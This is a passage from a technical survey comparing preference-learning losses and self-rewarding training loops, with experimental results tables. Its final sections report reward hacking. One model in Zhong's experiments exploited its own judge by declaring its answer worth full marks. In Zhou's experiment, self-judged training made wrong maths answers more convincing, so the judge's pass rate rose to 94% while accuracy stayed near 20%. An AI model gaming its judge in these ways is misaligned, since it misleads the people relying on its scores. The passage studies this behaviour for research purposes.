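A squared error isn't the only way to fit a group of scores. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, convert the scores of K answers into shares that add up to one:

s_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ exp(r_j/α).

The constant α sets how heavily the shares are weighted towards high scores. InfoNCA, the first of the two losses, converts the implicit rewards into shares q_i in the same way and minimises −Σ s_i log q_i. At the minimum, implicit rewards differ by the score differences divided by α. With two answers and α = 1, InfoNCA is the soft-label loss and has the same targets for βΔ_θ, 6 and 0.2. Like DPO's loss, it can fall while every answer in the group becomes less likely.

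NCA, the second loss, considers each answer's implicit reward u_i separately:

−Σ [s_i log σ(u_i) + (1/K) log σ(−u_i)].

The first term raises each answer in proportion to its share, and the second lowers all of them equally. They balance at u_i = log(K · s_i), so an answer with more than an equal share has a positive target. The targets for the chosen and rejected answers are +0.69 and −5.31 in pair A, and +0.10 and −0.10 in pair B. The gaps between targets are the same as InfoNCA's, but the loss now pushes the chosen answer's probability up, which counteracts the falling probabilities seen with DPO.

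NCA only partly restores the missing level, because the shares compare answers within a group. The better of two bad answers therefore also gets a positive target. QRPO avoids this by comparing each answer with the reference model's usual output. But both contrastive losses handle outliers better than a squared error, because the gradient with respect to any one implicit reward never exceeds 1.

The minimum in each row below applies to one pair, answer or group taken alone.

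| Loss | Data needed | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Gap regression (distillation, REBEL) | Two scored answers, no label | βΔ_θ = Δ_r |
| IPO | A labelled pair | βΔ_θ = ½ |
| RIPO | A labelled pair with its score gap | βΔ_θ = ½ + (β/β1)Δ_r |
| ML-RDPO | Labelled pairs, scored pairs or both | Slightly above Δ_r with both, Δ_r with scores only, none with a label only |
| QRPO | One scored answer and scored reference answers | Implicit reward = q − β log Z |
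| Kimi K2 | Several scored answers from the previous policy | Finite, with an added χ² penalty |
| SPPO | Several answers from the previous policy and their win probabilities | Finite, of the same form as Kimi K2's |
| InfoNCA | Two or more scored answers | Implicit rewards differ by the score differences divided by α |
| NCA | Two or more scored answers | Implicit reward = log(K · s_i) |

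## How the results compare with training on binary labels

A developer who has scored a set of answers can still keep only their order and train with ordinary DPO, so using the scores is worthwhile only if it leads to better models. Theory suggests the benefit could be large, but in most controlled experiments it is small or depends on the loss function.

### How many labels a rating is worth

The theoretical case rests on guarantees, which limit how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one. Let R be the largest possible reward, with no reward below zero, and let N be the number of training pairs. Leaving out constants and minor factors, Viano and colleagues give this limit for DPO:

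√(C · R² · e^(4R) / N).

C is larger when the training answers are a poor sample of what a policy might write. For ML-RDPO, which fits labels and ratings together, they prove a limit of

√(C · (R² + V) / N),

where V is the variance of the errors in the rating gaps.

If R rose from 1 to 3, the best answer would beat the worst 95% of the time instead of 73% under the Bradley-Terry model. A developer would then need about 27,000 times as many labelled pairs to keep the first limit the same, but at most nine times as many rated pairs to keep the second the same.

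These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that DPO needs that many labels. Viano and colleagues cite a conjecture that the exponential term is unavoidable when training uses only labels on a fixed dataset. They also cite a method that greatly reduces the term's effect by generating new answers during training.

The guarantees also require that the answers in each pair are independent samples from one policy and that the model can represent the best policy. For ML-RDPO, the rating errors must follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A judge that consistently overrates long answers violates this assumption, and collecting more data from the same judge won't correct that bias.

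RDPO, the version with a margin, doesn't need normally distributed errors. The limit on its error depends on the smaller of two errors, the one from learning with labels and the one in the ratings. Only the label error shrinks as the dataset grows, so ratings should help most when pairs are scarce. But the proof uses the ratio of these two errors to set β1, the constant that controls how much weight the ratings get, and developers don't know either error in practice.

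### Eight scores or 110 comparisons

Mohsin and colleagues instead count the observations needed to rank K answers to one problem. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and seeing every pair takes about 110 random draws on average if pairs can repeat. Eight exact scores give the same ranking. In general, random comparisons require on the order of K² log K observations and scores require K, so scores reduce the number needed by a factor of order K log K, which Mohsin and colleagues put at about 24 for eight answers.

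The saving is much smaller without the random draws. Comparing each pair once takes 28 comparisons, and a good sorting procedure needs at most 16. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing each pair based on earlier results removes much of the advantage, but argue that developers usually collect labels in batches and can't wait for one result before choosing the next pair. Their proof also assumes the scores are exact, but a judge's scores are inexact.

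Neither argument is very relevant to a self-rewarding loop, where the labels are derived from the scores. Once a judge has scored eight answers, the scores give labels for all 28 pairs without further judging. Only experiments can show whether the loss should also use the size of the gaps between scores.

### Adding ratings to DPO

Viano and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings. They compared their methods with six others, including DPO, IPO, gap regression and NVIDIA's soft-label loss RPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the trained models' answers against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

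A method that used ratings came first in all six settings. RDPO came first in the three Arena-Hard settings and second or third in the three AlpacaEval settings, where ML-RDPO came first for Mistral and Zephyr and RPO came first for Llama. RPO might have done better in NVIDIA's original form, since Viano and colleagues describe it with the two distributions swapped.

Viano and colleagues tuned their own methods more than they tuned DPO. On Zephyr-7B, they tried five levels of trust in the ratings for each of their two main methods and kept the level with the best AlpacaEval win rate. For DPO, they used one standard setting.

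| RDPO: β1 | Win rate | ML-RDPO: V | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

Zephyr-7B started at 15.1%, so the wrong setting could eliminate the benefit of training or make the model worse. AlpacaEval was also one of the two final tests, which favours the tuned methods on that test. The Arena-Hard results are more convincing, as are those for Llama and Mistral, which reused Zephyr's settings.

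The right level of trust also depends on the model. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the best β1 was 0.005, a twentieth of the value for Zephyr. Viano and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain why. Ratings helped more on the three SmolLM2 models, which have between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, than on the larger ones. If that trend continues, results from small models may overstate how much ratings would help a large one.

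### Wrong and missing ratings

To test the effect of bad ratings, Viano and colleagues swapped the two scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs and trained Llama-3.1-8B with RDPO. As the number of swaps rose, performance fell quickly with β1 = 1/40, which relies heavily on the ratings, but hardly changed with β1 = 1/10. Adding random noise to the ratings gave similar results on all three models.

The swapping test is an easy one because the labels stayed correct. Suppose a pair's scores differ by two points. After a swap, RDPO's margin is −2 with β1 = 1/10 and −8 with β1 = 1/40. The starting gradient weight falls to 0.12 and 0.0003 respectively, so high trust in the scores (β1 = 1/40) practically removes the pair from training, but the loss never pushes the pair in the wrong direction. In a self-rewarding loop, the same mistake would also reverse the label, and high trust would then train the model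 toward the wrong answer at almost full strength.

Missing ratings did less damage. When Viano and colleagues removed half of the ratings, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO on Mistral-7B, the only model they tested.

### The same scores and the same tuning budget

Matrenok and colleagues ran a more even comparison, training 225 models with each of four methods. One reward model, ArmoRM, supplied all the chat scores. DPO and SimPO used only the order of the two answers, REBEL used the gap between their scores, and QRPO used each answer's score, converted to a rank. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model. It compares the average log probability per token and requires a fixed margin between the two answers.

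For each combination of model and chat dataset, Matrenok and colleagues tried every method with nine settings of β and the learning rate and six ways of preparing the data, then picked the best model on validation prompts. The chat rows below give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last row gives the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Model and data | Start | DPO (label) | SimPO (label) | REBEL (gap) | QRPO (single scores) |
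|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 20.9% | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

REBEL's loss includes the gap, which DPO's does not, but REBEL never beat DPO by more than 0.1 points in any row. The reason may be its squared loss, or that Matrenok and colleagues ran it for only one round when it was designed to run for several.

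QRPO led or tied for the lead everywhere, beating DPO by up to 10.4 points. But SimPO came within three points of QRPO in every chat row without using the size of any score. A better loss on binary labels therefore achieved much of QRPO's advantage over DPO in chat. Programming gives stronger evidence for using scores, because SimPO barely improved on the starting model there. But QRPO beat DPO by only 2.5 points in programming, and each result varied by a point or more between runs.

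Training on scores may also help to control answer length. ArmoRM's developers trained it to counteract the usual preference for long answers, and Matrenok and colleagues suspect that some of this correction is lost when its scores are converted to binary labels. In their best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, the implicit reward rose with answer length under DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO or REBEL. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, yet its implicit reward rose just as much with length.

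The UltraFeedback results are harder to reconcile with this. QRPO's Llama model had an ordinary win rate of 65.6%, almost 16 points above its length-controlled rate, while DPO's ordinary rate was 34.3%, about five points below its length-controlled rate. QRPO's lead over DPO is three times as large without the length correction.

### Training and testing with the same judge

Another weakness of chat benchmarks is that the test judge may rate answers differently from the judge that labelled the training data. Sun and colleagues avoided this by using the same 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model for both. Their experiment measures how well each method learns that model's preferences, but it can't show whether people would like the answers.

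They sampled answers to 120,000 prompts written by chatbot users, paired the best answer to each prompt with a random one, and trained Llama 3 models of two sizes. The table shows how often the reward model rated a trained model's answer to an AlpacaEval prompt above the answer from that model's starting version.

| Training | Uses score gaps | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 71.6% | 82.2% |
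| SimPO | No | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Soft label (RPO) | Yes | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| Squared error | Yes | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| Soft label, four answers | Yes | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Soft label, four fresh answers | Yes | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| Squared error, four fresh answers | Yes | 74.8% | 76.1% |

With two answers per prompt, soft labels did about as well as DPO, even though the scores were correct by definition. The squared loss also used the score gaps and was clearly worse, which fits REBEL's results. The 70B figures come from single runs, so differences of a point or two there mean little.

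Having the current model write new answers throughout training made more difference than using the gaps. It raised the soft-label win rate by 5.6 points for the 8B model and 4.5 points for the 70B model. If a study compares DPO on an old dataset with a score-based method on fresh answers, this gain could easily be mistaken for an effect of the scores. Training on fresh answers with the squared loss was less stable, and one run broke down partway through, but all the soft-label runs stayed stable.

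The advantage of fresh answers depended on accurate scores. Sun and colleagues repeated the training with a reward model they had fitted to the preference labels, as a developer with only human labels would have to. The win rates fell to 58.5% and 52.2%, far below those of DPO trained directly on the same labels. Turning labels into continuous scores doesn't add information, and here the extra step introduced errors that the policy learned to exploit.

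Sun and colleagues also checked how well MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, tracked training progress. In a run where the reward model's scores rose steadily, the MT-Bench score moved up and down with no clear trend. Small MT-Bench gains, including the 0.3 points NVIDIA reported for three rounds of RPO, are therefore weak evidence in favor of a loss function.

### Graded scores for mathematical solutions

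Mohsin and colleagues report some of the largest gains over binary labels. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model graded eight solutions to each of 450 maths problems on correctness, efficiency and coherence. The first phase of training paired the best solution with each of the others, and the second used more closely matched pairs, some with revised solutions. Binary DPO used only the distinction between correct and incorrect solutions. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on three mathematics benchmarks.

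| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 42.1% | 38.5% | 48.3% |
| Binary DPO | 65.3% | 43.2% | 39.4% | 49.3% |
| First phase only | 66.1% | 43.7% | 37.8% | 49.2% |
| Both phases | 69.8% | 48.7% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

Binary DPO also trailed by about three points on programming and on a test of causal reasoning. But the loss Mohsin and colleagues give is the ordinary DPO loss, so the scores affect training only by determining the pairs. The experiment therefore compares two ways of building a dataset.

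The first phase, which relies most directly on the ranking of the eight solutions, had a slightly lower average than binary DPO for all seven models that Mohsin and colleagues tested. The gain came with the second phase, which added both the revised solutions and the closer pairs, so it is unclear how much the graded scores contributed.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper claims. With three runs per method, the reported t-statistics correspond to two-sided p-values of about 0.003 to 0.005, not below 0.0001. None meets the paper's corrected threshold of 0.0024. The differences are still large compared with the spread between runs, which was about half a point.

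Another test varied the amount of second-phase data and measured the win rate on held-out preference comparisons. With a quarter of the data, binary DPO was ahead by about one point on all three models tested. With half the data, it was behind by about two points, and the gap grew slightly as more data was added. One would expect the opposite from a method whose main theoretical advantage is needing less data. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of examples before it can use fine distinctions.

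Accuracy on held-out preference pairs may also be a poor predictor of how well a model writes. *ECHO* (2026) reports that across 17 training runs on UltraFeedback, the runs that ranked held-out answers more accurately tended to write worse answers. Ordinary DPO ranked 63% of the held-out pairs correctly, and a reward model scored its answers higher than the starting model's on 68% of 300 prompts. Another run ranked 68% of the pairs correctly, but its answers scored higher than the starting model's on only 26% of the prompts.

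### The loss and the data

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and found none significantly better than the original. It estimates that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about 10 for the general type of training and 50 for model size.

Some of the losses may still be better than others. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a spread of 2.3 points between runs, and the test was strict because it covered so many variants. A variant would have needed a lead of roughly six points to pass, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of one or two points. Many papers claim gains of that size from far fewer runs.

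Scores may be more useful for choosing data than for changing the loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used reward scores to select examples from several public preference datasets, but kept the DPO training procedure fixed and still trained on binary labels. The selected mixture was smaller than the individual datasets it was compared with, but models trained on it did better on a range of benchmarks.

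### The model's own scores against an outside scorer

Self-rewarding changes where the training signal comes from, so a fair test has to change only the scorer and keep the prompts, the number of answers and the loss the same. Zhou and colleagues ran such a test with Mistral-7B. In each of three rounds, they had the model write four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, then trained it with DPO on the resulting pairs. The scores came from the model's written grades, from its implicit reward, or from Skywork-Reward-8B, a separate reward model of about the same size.

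The outside reward model gave better results than the model's own written grades, which is not surprising given how weak the Mistral judges were. A stronger self-judge might have narrowed the difference.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the model's two internal signals, its written grades and its implicit reward, preferred different answers in 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as two unrelated signals would. They disagreed this often even on pairs that the model had just trained on. The implicit reward usually matches the labels in those pairs, so the disagreement suggests that the new judge would have reversed many of the old judge's decisions.

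The remedy is to train the two signals to agree. At each step, the model compares two answers using both signals. If one signal is confident, an extra loss pulls the other towards it, and a further term pushes both away from 50%. DPO then uses only the pairs on which the signals agree. This method did better than the outside reward model and improved the length-controlled win rate by 14%.

However, the comparison with the outside reward model was no longer fair. The new method updated its labels during training, penalised long answers, and averaged its judgments over two prompts and both orders of the answers. The outside reward model had none of these advantages. It could also have benefited from discarding doubtful pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that the language model's own signals were better.

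Other experiments suggest that the scorer's accuracy matters more than whether the scorer is the policy itself. In 2025 experiments by Wang and colleagues, only the larger of two outside judges clearly beat self-grading. In mathematics, Prasad and colleagues got better results from agreement among the model's own solutions than from an outside reward model. None of these experiments compared self-grading with new human labels on the same answers, which would show most directly what the model loses when people stop labelling.

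## What happens when the loop is repeated

A developer can repeat a self-rewarding loop for as many rounds as the budget allows. Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds, and most later experiments ran three or four. It isn't obvious why repetition should help, because a model that trains only on its own answers and scores gets no new information about the world between rounds.

### Sharpening what the model already favours

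Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training can't create information, but argue that it can make a model's existing knowledge easier to extract, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A language model can easily compute the probability of an answer it is shown, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently every time. A model can therefore rate an answer highly and still rarely write it.

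Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for any training that shifts a model towards the answers it scores highest. The simplest case uses the log probability of an answer as its score. Putting r = log π into the formula for the best policy gives

π_opt ∝ π · exp(log π / β) = π^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, each update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, which become 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling.

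| | Likelier answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Round 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Round 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Round 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The calculation is the same whichever answer is correct. Three rounds raise accuracy from 60% to 96% if the more likely answer is right, and cut it from 40% to 4% if that answer is wrong.

Sharpening can hurt even a model that is usually right, because it works on whole texts rather than final answers. Suppose the correct answer has three wordings with a probability of 20% each, while a wrong answer has one wording with a probability of 40%. The model starts out right 60% of the time, but this falls to 43% after one round and 16% after two. Voting on final answers avoids the problem by counting the three wordings together.

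The benefit of sharpening therefore depends on whether a model's most likely answers tend to be its best ones. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models and six tasks by sampling 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable. This often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning some of the models on the kept answers also improved performance. They did not repeat the loop in these experiments.

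A model also has to generate its most probable answer before training can reinforce it. If that answer has a probability of one in a thousand, a developer needs about a thousand samples to see it once. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that only samples and scores answers from the starting model, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to the average of 1/π(y*), where π(y*) is the probability that the starting model assigns to its most probable answer, y*.

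### A guarantee for repeated rounds

Fu and colleagues extended this analysis to many rounds. In each round, training fits the difference between the log probabilities of two answers from the current model, and the new model becomes the reference for the next round.

They measure how unsure the model is with the policy condition number,

κ = average over prompts of 1/π(y* | x).

If the model's most likely answer always has a probability of 50%, κ is 2, and if it always has a probability of 1%, κ is 100. Prompts where this probability is low dominate the average, so a model whose most likely answer has a probability of 50% on half of the prompts and 1% on the other half has a κ of 51. Long answers make κ very large. If no token in a 100-token answer has a probability above 90%, the whole answer has a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, and κ is more than 37,000.

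Fu and colleagues count a round as a failure on a prompt if the new model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one half. Above one half, greedy decoding is certain to find that answer, and below it greedy decoding can miss it. They prove that on the hardest problems, one round of training on n pairs fails at a rate of at least about

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n),

where κ₀ is the condition number of the starting model and |Π| is the number of policies that the model could represent. If κ₀ · log|Π| is about as large as n, no algorithm can make the failure rate small in a single round.

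Their main theorem covers T rounds. It limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The whole limit shrinks as 1/√n, so using four times as many pairs per round halves it. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and it decays exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3.

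Fu and colleagues conclude that repeating the loop rescues a model from a poor start, but their theorem supports this less strongly than the exponential decay suggests. Their definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c and the second term can't exceed the first. The limit therefore falls by at most half, however many rounds a developer runs. In the example, κ₀ is at most 100, so the sum in the brackets starts at 20 or less and can't fall below 10.

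The theorem also doesn't guarantee correctness. It shows that the model comes to put most of its probability on the answer it scores highest, and a model that became certain of a wrong answer to every prompt would still satisfy it. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as building internal consistency rather than fitting an outside preference. The score in their analysis is the model's log probability, so the guarantee doesn't cover written grades.

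Real self-rewarding loops improve quickly at first and then level off, as the theory predicts. But at least two practical problems could produce the same pattern.

### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

DPO learns from the contrast between two answers. If the same model writes both, and each round makes its answers better and less varied, the contrast fades. Wang and colleagues measured this loss of contrast in a four-round replication with Llama 3.1-8B, using GPT-4o-mini to score the pairs from every round on the same scale. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar.

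The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this slows learning. Apart from a constant, it is a weight between 0 and 1 multiplied by

∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected).

Each term is the change to the model's parameters that would make that answer more likely. When the answers are nearly the same, the two changes nearly cancel, and the weight is too small to make up for it. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the changes is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' representations. The constant varies from pair to pair, so the proof doesn't show how soon training will stall.

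Their remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes rejected answers from the past and chosen answers from a preview of the next model. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
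3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers for the current model to score.
4. If the best of these beats the chosen answer, it takes its place. The rejected answer stays the same.
5. DPO trains the current model on the updated pairs, and the result starts the next round.

Suppose the current model's answers score between 4.0 and 4.7, while the original model's worst answer scores 2.5. The ordinary loop would train on a gap of 0.7. Replacing the worst current answer with the old one widens the gap to 2.2, and also replacing the best current answer with a future one that scores 4.9 widens it to 2.4.

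| Training of Llama 3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.92% | 8.8% |
| Past rejected answers only, four rounds | 25.73% | 13.4% |
| Past rejected and future chosen answers, two rounds | 27.94% | 14.6% |

The past rejected answers account for most of the improvement. Replacing the ordinary loop with the full method also raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.53% to 34.01% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 35.57% to 38.70% for Llama 3.1-70B. It made almost no difference to Llama 3.2-3B, which the ordinary loop had barely improved. Wang and colleagues say their method can only amplify an improvement that self-rewarding already produces.

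The experiment ran for two rounds instead of four because each round trains two models. Even so, the method had to generate and score 50% more answers than the ordinary loop. Two rounds are too few to show whether the method prevents improvement from stalling. The version with only past rejected answers ran for four rounds and still levelled off, with successive gains of 5.6, 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points.

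### When labelling mistakes build up

The other problem is that the model must pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. The choice is close to random, but DPO trains on it as if it were certain. The trained model judges the next round's answers, so the mistake can carry over into that round's labels. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tries to detect these doubtful labels by checking whether the previous round's model ranks the answers the same way.

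Their method, also called CREAM, uses the implicit reward as its score, because models of about 7 billion parameters got worse after a single round on their own written grades. The model writes five answers to a prompt and ranks them by implicit reward, and the model from the previous round ranks the same five. Five answers form ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. CREAM rescales this to a consistency rate between 0 and 1,

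C = (τ + 1)/2,

which is 0.8 here. It then averages C over all the prompts in the round and trains on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers with the soft-label loss, using C as the probability that the chosen answer is better. At C = 0.8, the target for βΔ_θ is 1.39. CREAM uses one average for the whole round, however, so a clear win gets the same soft label as a near-tie. It makes the model more cautious in general, but doesn't single out the doubtful pairs.

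The main experiments ran the loop for two rounds on Llama-3 and Llama-2 models. The researchers also ran it for up to five rounds and found that CREAM helped keep the model from getting worse. Most prompts were training questions, without the answers, from five benchmarks in science, common sense and school maths. The table shows average accuracy on the test questions.

| Model and method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
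|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, ordinary loop | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama-3, fixed soft label | 80.24% | 80.89% | 81.29% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% |
| Llama-3, outside scorer | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% |
| Llama-2, ordinary loop | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Llama-2, fixed soft label | 49.35% | 48.22% | 49.95% |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Llama-2, outside scorer | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |

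The ordinary loop badly damaged Llama-2, the weaker model, and CREAM prevented this damage. A fixed, hand-tuned soft label prevented nearly as much of it. CREAM left Llama-2 only about one point above where it started, since softening labels can keep a model from learning its own mistakes but can't supply knowledge it lacks. The outside scorer, a separate reward model that also had the benchmarks' correct answers, added ten points.

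In the ordinary loop, successive Llama-3 models had a consistency rate of only 0.39 after the first round and 0.46 after the second. Two unrelated rankings would give a rate of 0.5. With CREAM, the rates were 0.73 and 0.92. Part of this increase is probably automatic, since soft labels change the model less and similar models rank answers alike. Despite this agreement, CREAM's rankings were still right no more than 70% of the time.

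### Ten rounds with a judge that keeps learning

In some loops, the model writes its own questions as well as its own answers, so the questions can also get worse over repeated rounds. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that a model's self-written maths questions were increasingly invalid in later rounds. Keeping only questions with consistent answers made this worse. The questions also became repetitive, and filters that compared their wording missed cases where two questions were mathematically the same. To address these problems, the researchers train the model to reject invalid questions and use a fixed copy of the original model to judge whether a question is new.

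*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) kept improving for ten rounds of a loop of this kind, while two earlier systems, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked after two. In J-Zero, a Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them and a Judge scores the answers. The Challenger earns more reward when the Solver scores badly, with a penalty for repeating itself. The Solver then trains by reinforcement learning on the tasks where its scores vary most, which keeps some contrast between good and bad answers.

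The Judge trains last in each round. Chu and colleagues wanted it to learn from pairs it hadn't labelled itself, so they built two kinds of pairs in which one answer should be better because of how the system produced it.

In the first kind, the Solver and the Challenger answer the same task, and the Solver's answer counts as better because the Challenger has been trained only to set tasks, not to answer them. In the second kind, the Challenger splits a task into smaller ones, the Solver answers each of them, and the Challenger combines the answers. The combined answer counts as better than the Solver's single attempt at the whole task. These pairs are meant to give the Judge examples of answers slightly better than the Solver can yet write in one attempt.

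To check the labels, Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. In the first round, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the labels that ranked the Solver's answer above the Challenger's. Agreement fell to about 66% later, when the tasks had become harder for both. Claude preferred the combined answers in only 21.1% of the first round's comparisons, so most of the labels favoring them were probably wrong. That share passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

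The table gives average benchmark scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, with each method at its best round.

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

With a fixed Judge, the scores kept pace with those from a trained Judge for three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues infer that the Solver had improved to the point where the fixed Judge could no longer tell its answers apart. Training the Judge seems to have sustained the improvement, especially on open-ended tasks.

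Updating the Judge explains less of J-Zero's lead over the earlier systems. The fixed Judge alone produced about four fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three fifths of the gain on open-ended ones. That Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers describe the method as starting from zero data, but Skywork's developers had already trained this model on preference data. R-Zero relies on voting among its own answers, and G-Zero has no judge, so neither had this outside help. J-Zero's rounds are also short, at 15 Solver training steps each, so ten of them are not comparable to ten rounds of Yuan and colleagues' loop. Chu and colleagues tested only base models of up to 8 billion parameters.

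### Sixty runs from the same starting point

If a loop amplifies whatever a model slightly favours, small chance differences early in training could have large effects later. With the squaring update, a preference of 52% to 48% becomes 93% to 7% after five rounds. An experiment in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) is consistent with this, though it wasn't designed to test it. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately.

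Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times from the same starting point, on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most prompts were about the model itself, such as its feelings or the risks of AI, and others posed moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. In half of the runs, Zhong simply asked the model what reward the answer deserved. In the other half, Zhong told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

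The model was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Training rewarded the model for naming a valid number but did not directly reward high numbers. Even before training, the model scored its own answers generously, choosing 9 in 42 of the 71 cases where it gave a single number.

All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed human-like feelings, while others wrote blissfully about loving the universe, wrote like a Party loyalist, or produced strings of hyphenated words. At least one learned to exploit its own judge by stating that its answer deserved full marks. The trained models gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China, whereas the original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 from Alibaba.

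The original model also always denied having feelings or being conscious, while many of the trained models claimed one or the other. Zhong warns that many of the trained models had started answering "yes" to almost any question, so these claims are weak evidence that they hold a settled view of themselves. The lack of grading criteria may also have left the models unusually free to drift. Zhong did not run the experiment with DPO or with grading criteria, so it is unclear whether Yuan and colleagues' loop would produce similarly scattered results.

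## When the score rises and the answers do not improve

Reward hacking raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure, as when one of Zhong's models claimed full marks for its own answer. It differs from the random noise that Viano and colleagues added to their ratings because a model can learn to exploit its judge's consistent mistakes. It is hard to detect if the answers look normal. The clearest measurements of it come from mathematics, where a program can check the result.

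### A pass rate of 94% with one answer in five correct

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou added a hidden check to a self-rewarding loop. In each of two iterations, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Separately, a program compared the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions with the correct ones, and neither the judge nor the training had access to this comparison.

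Zhou kept the model's accuracy low on purpose by turning off its reasoning mode and requiring a short, structured answer. This left plenty of wrong answers for the judge to catch. Zhou instructed the judge to be strict and to solve each problem independently.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts (one run) | 65.1% | 90.6% |

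The same model wrote and judged the answers, so the judge might have become more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original model judge the new answers to a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. They were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but the arithmetic was wrong.

In a control experiment, Zhou kept the data and algorithm the same but rewarded answers that matched the correct result. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy changed by less than one point. The inflation was therefore caused by the judge's verdicts, not by DPO alone. However, correct rewards barely raised accuracy in this setup, so the experiment can't show how much real improvement the judge's bad rewards prevented.

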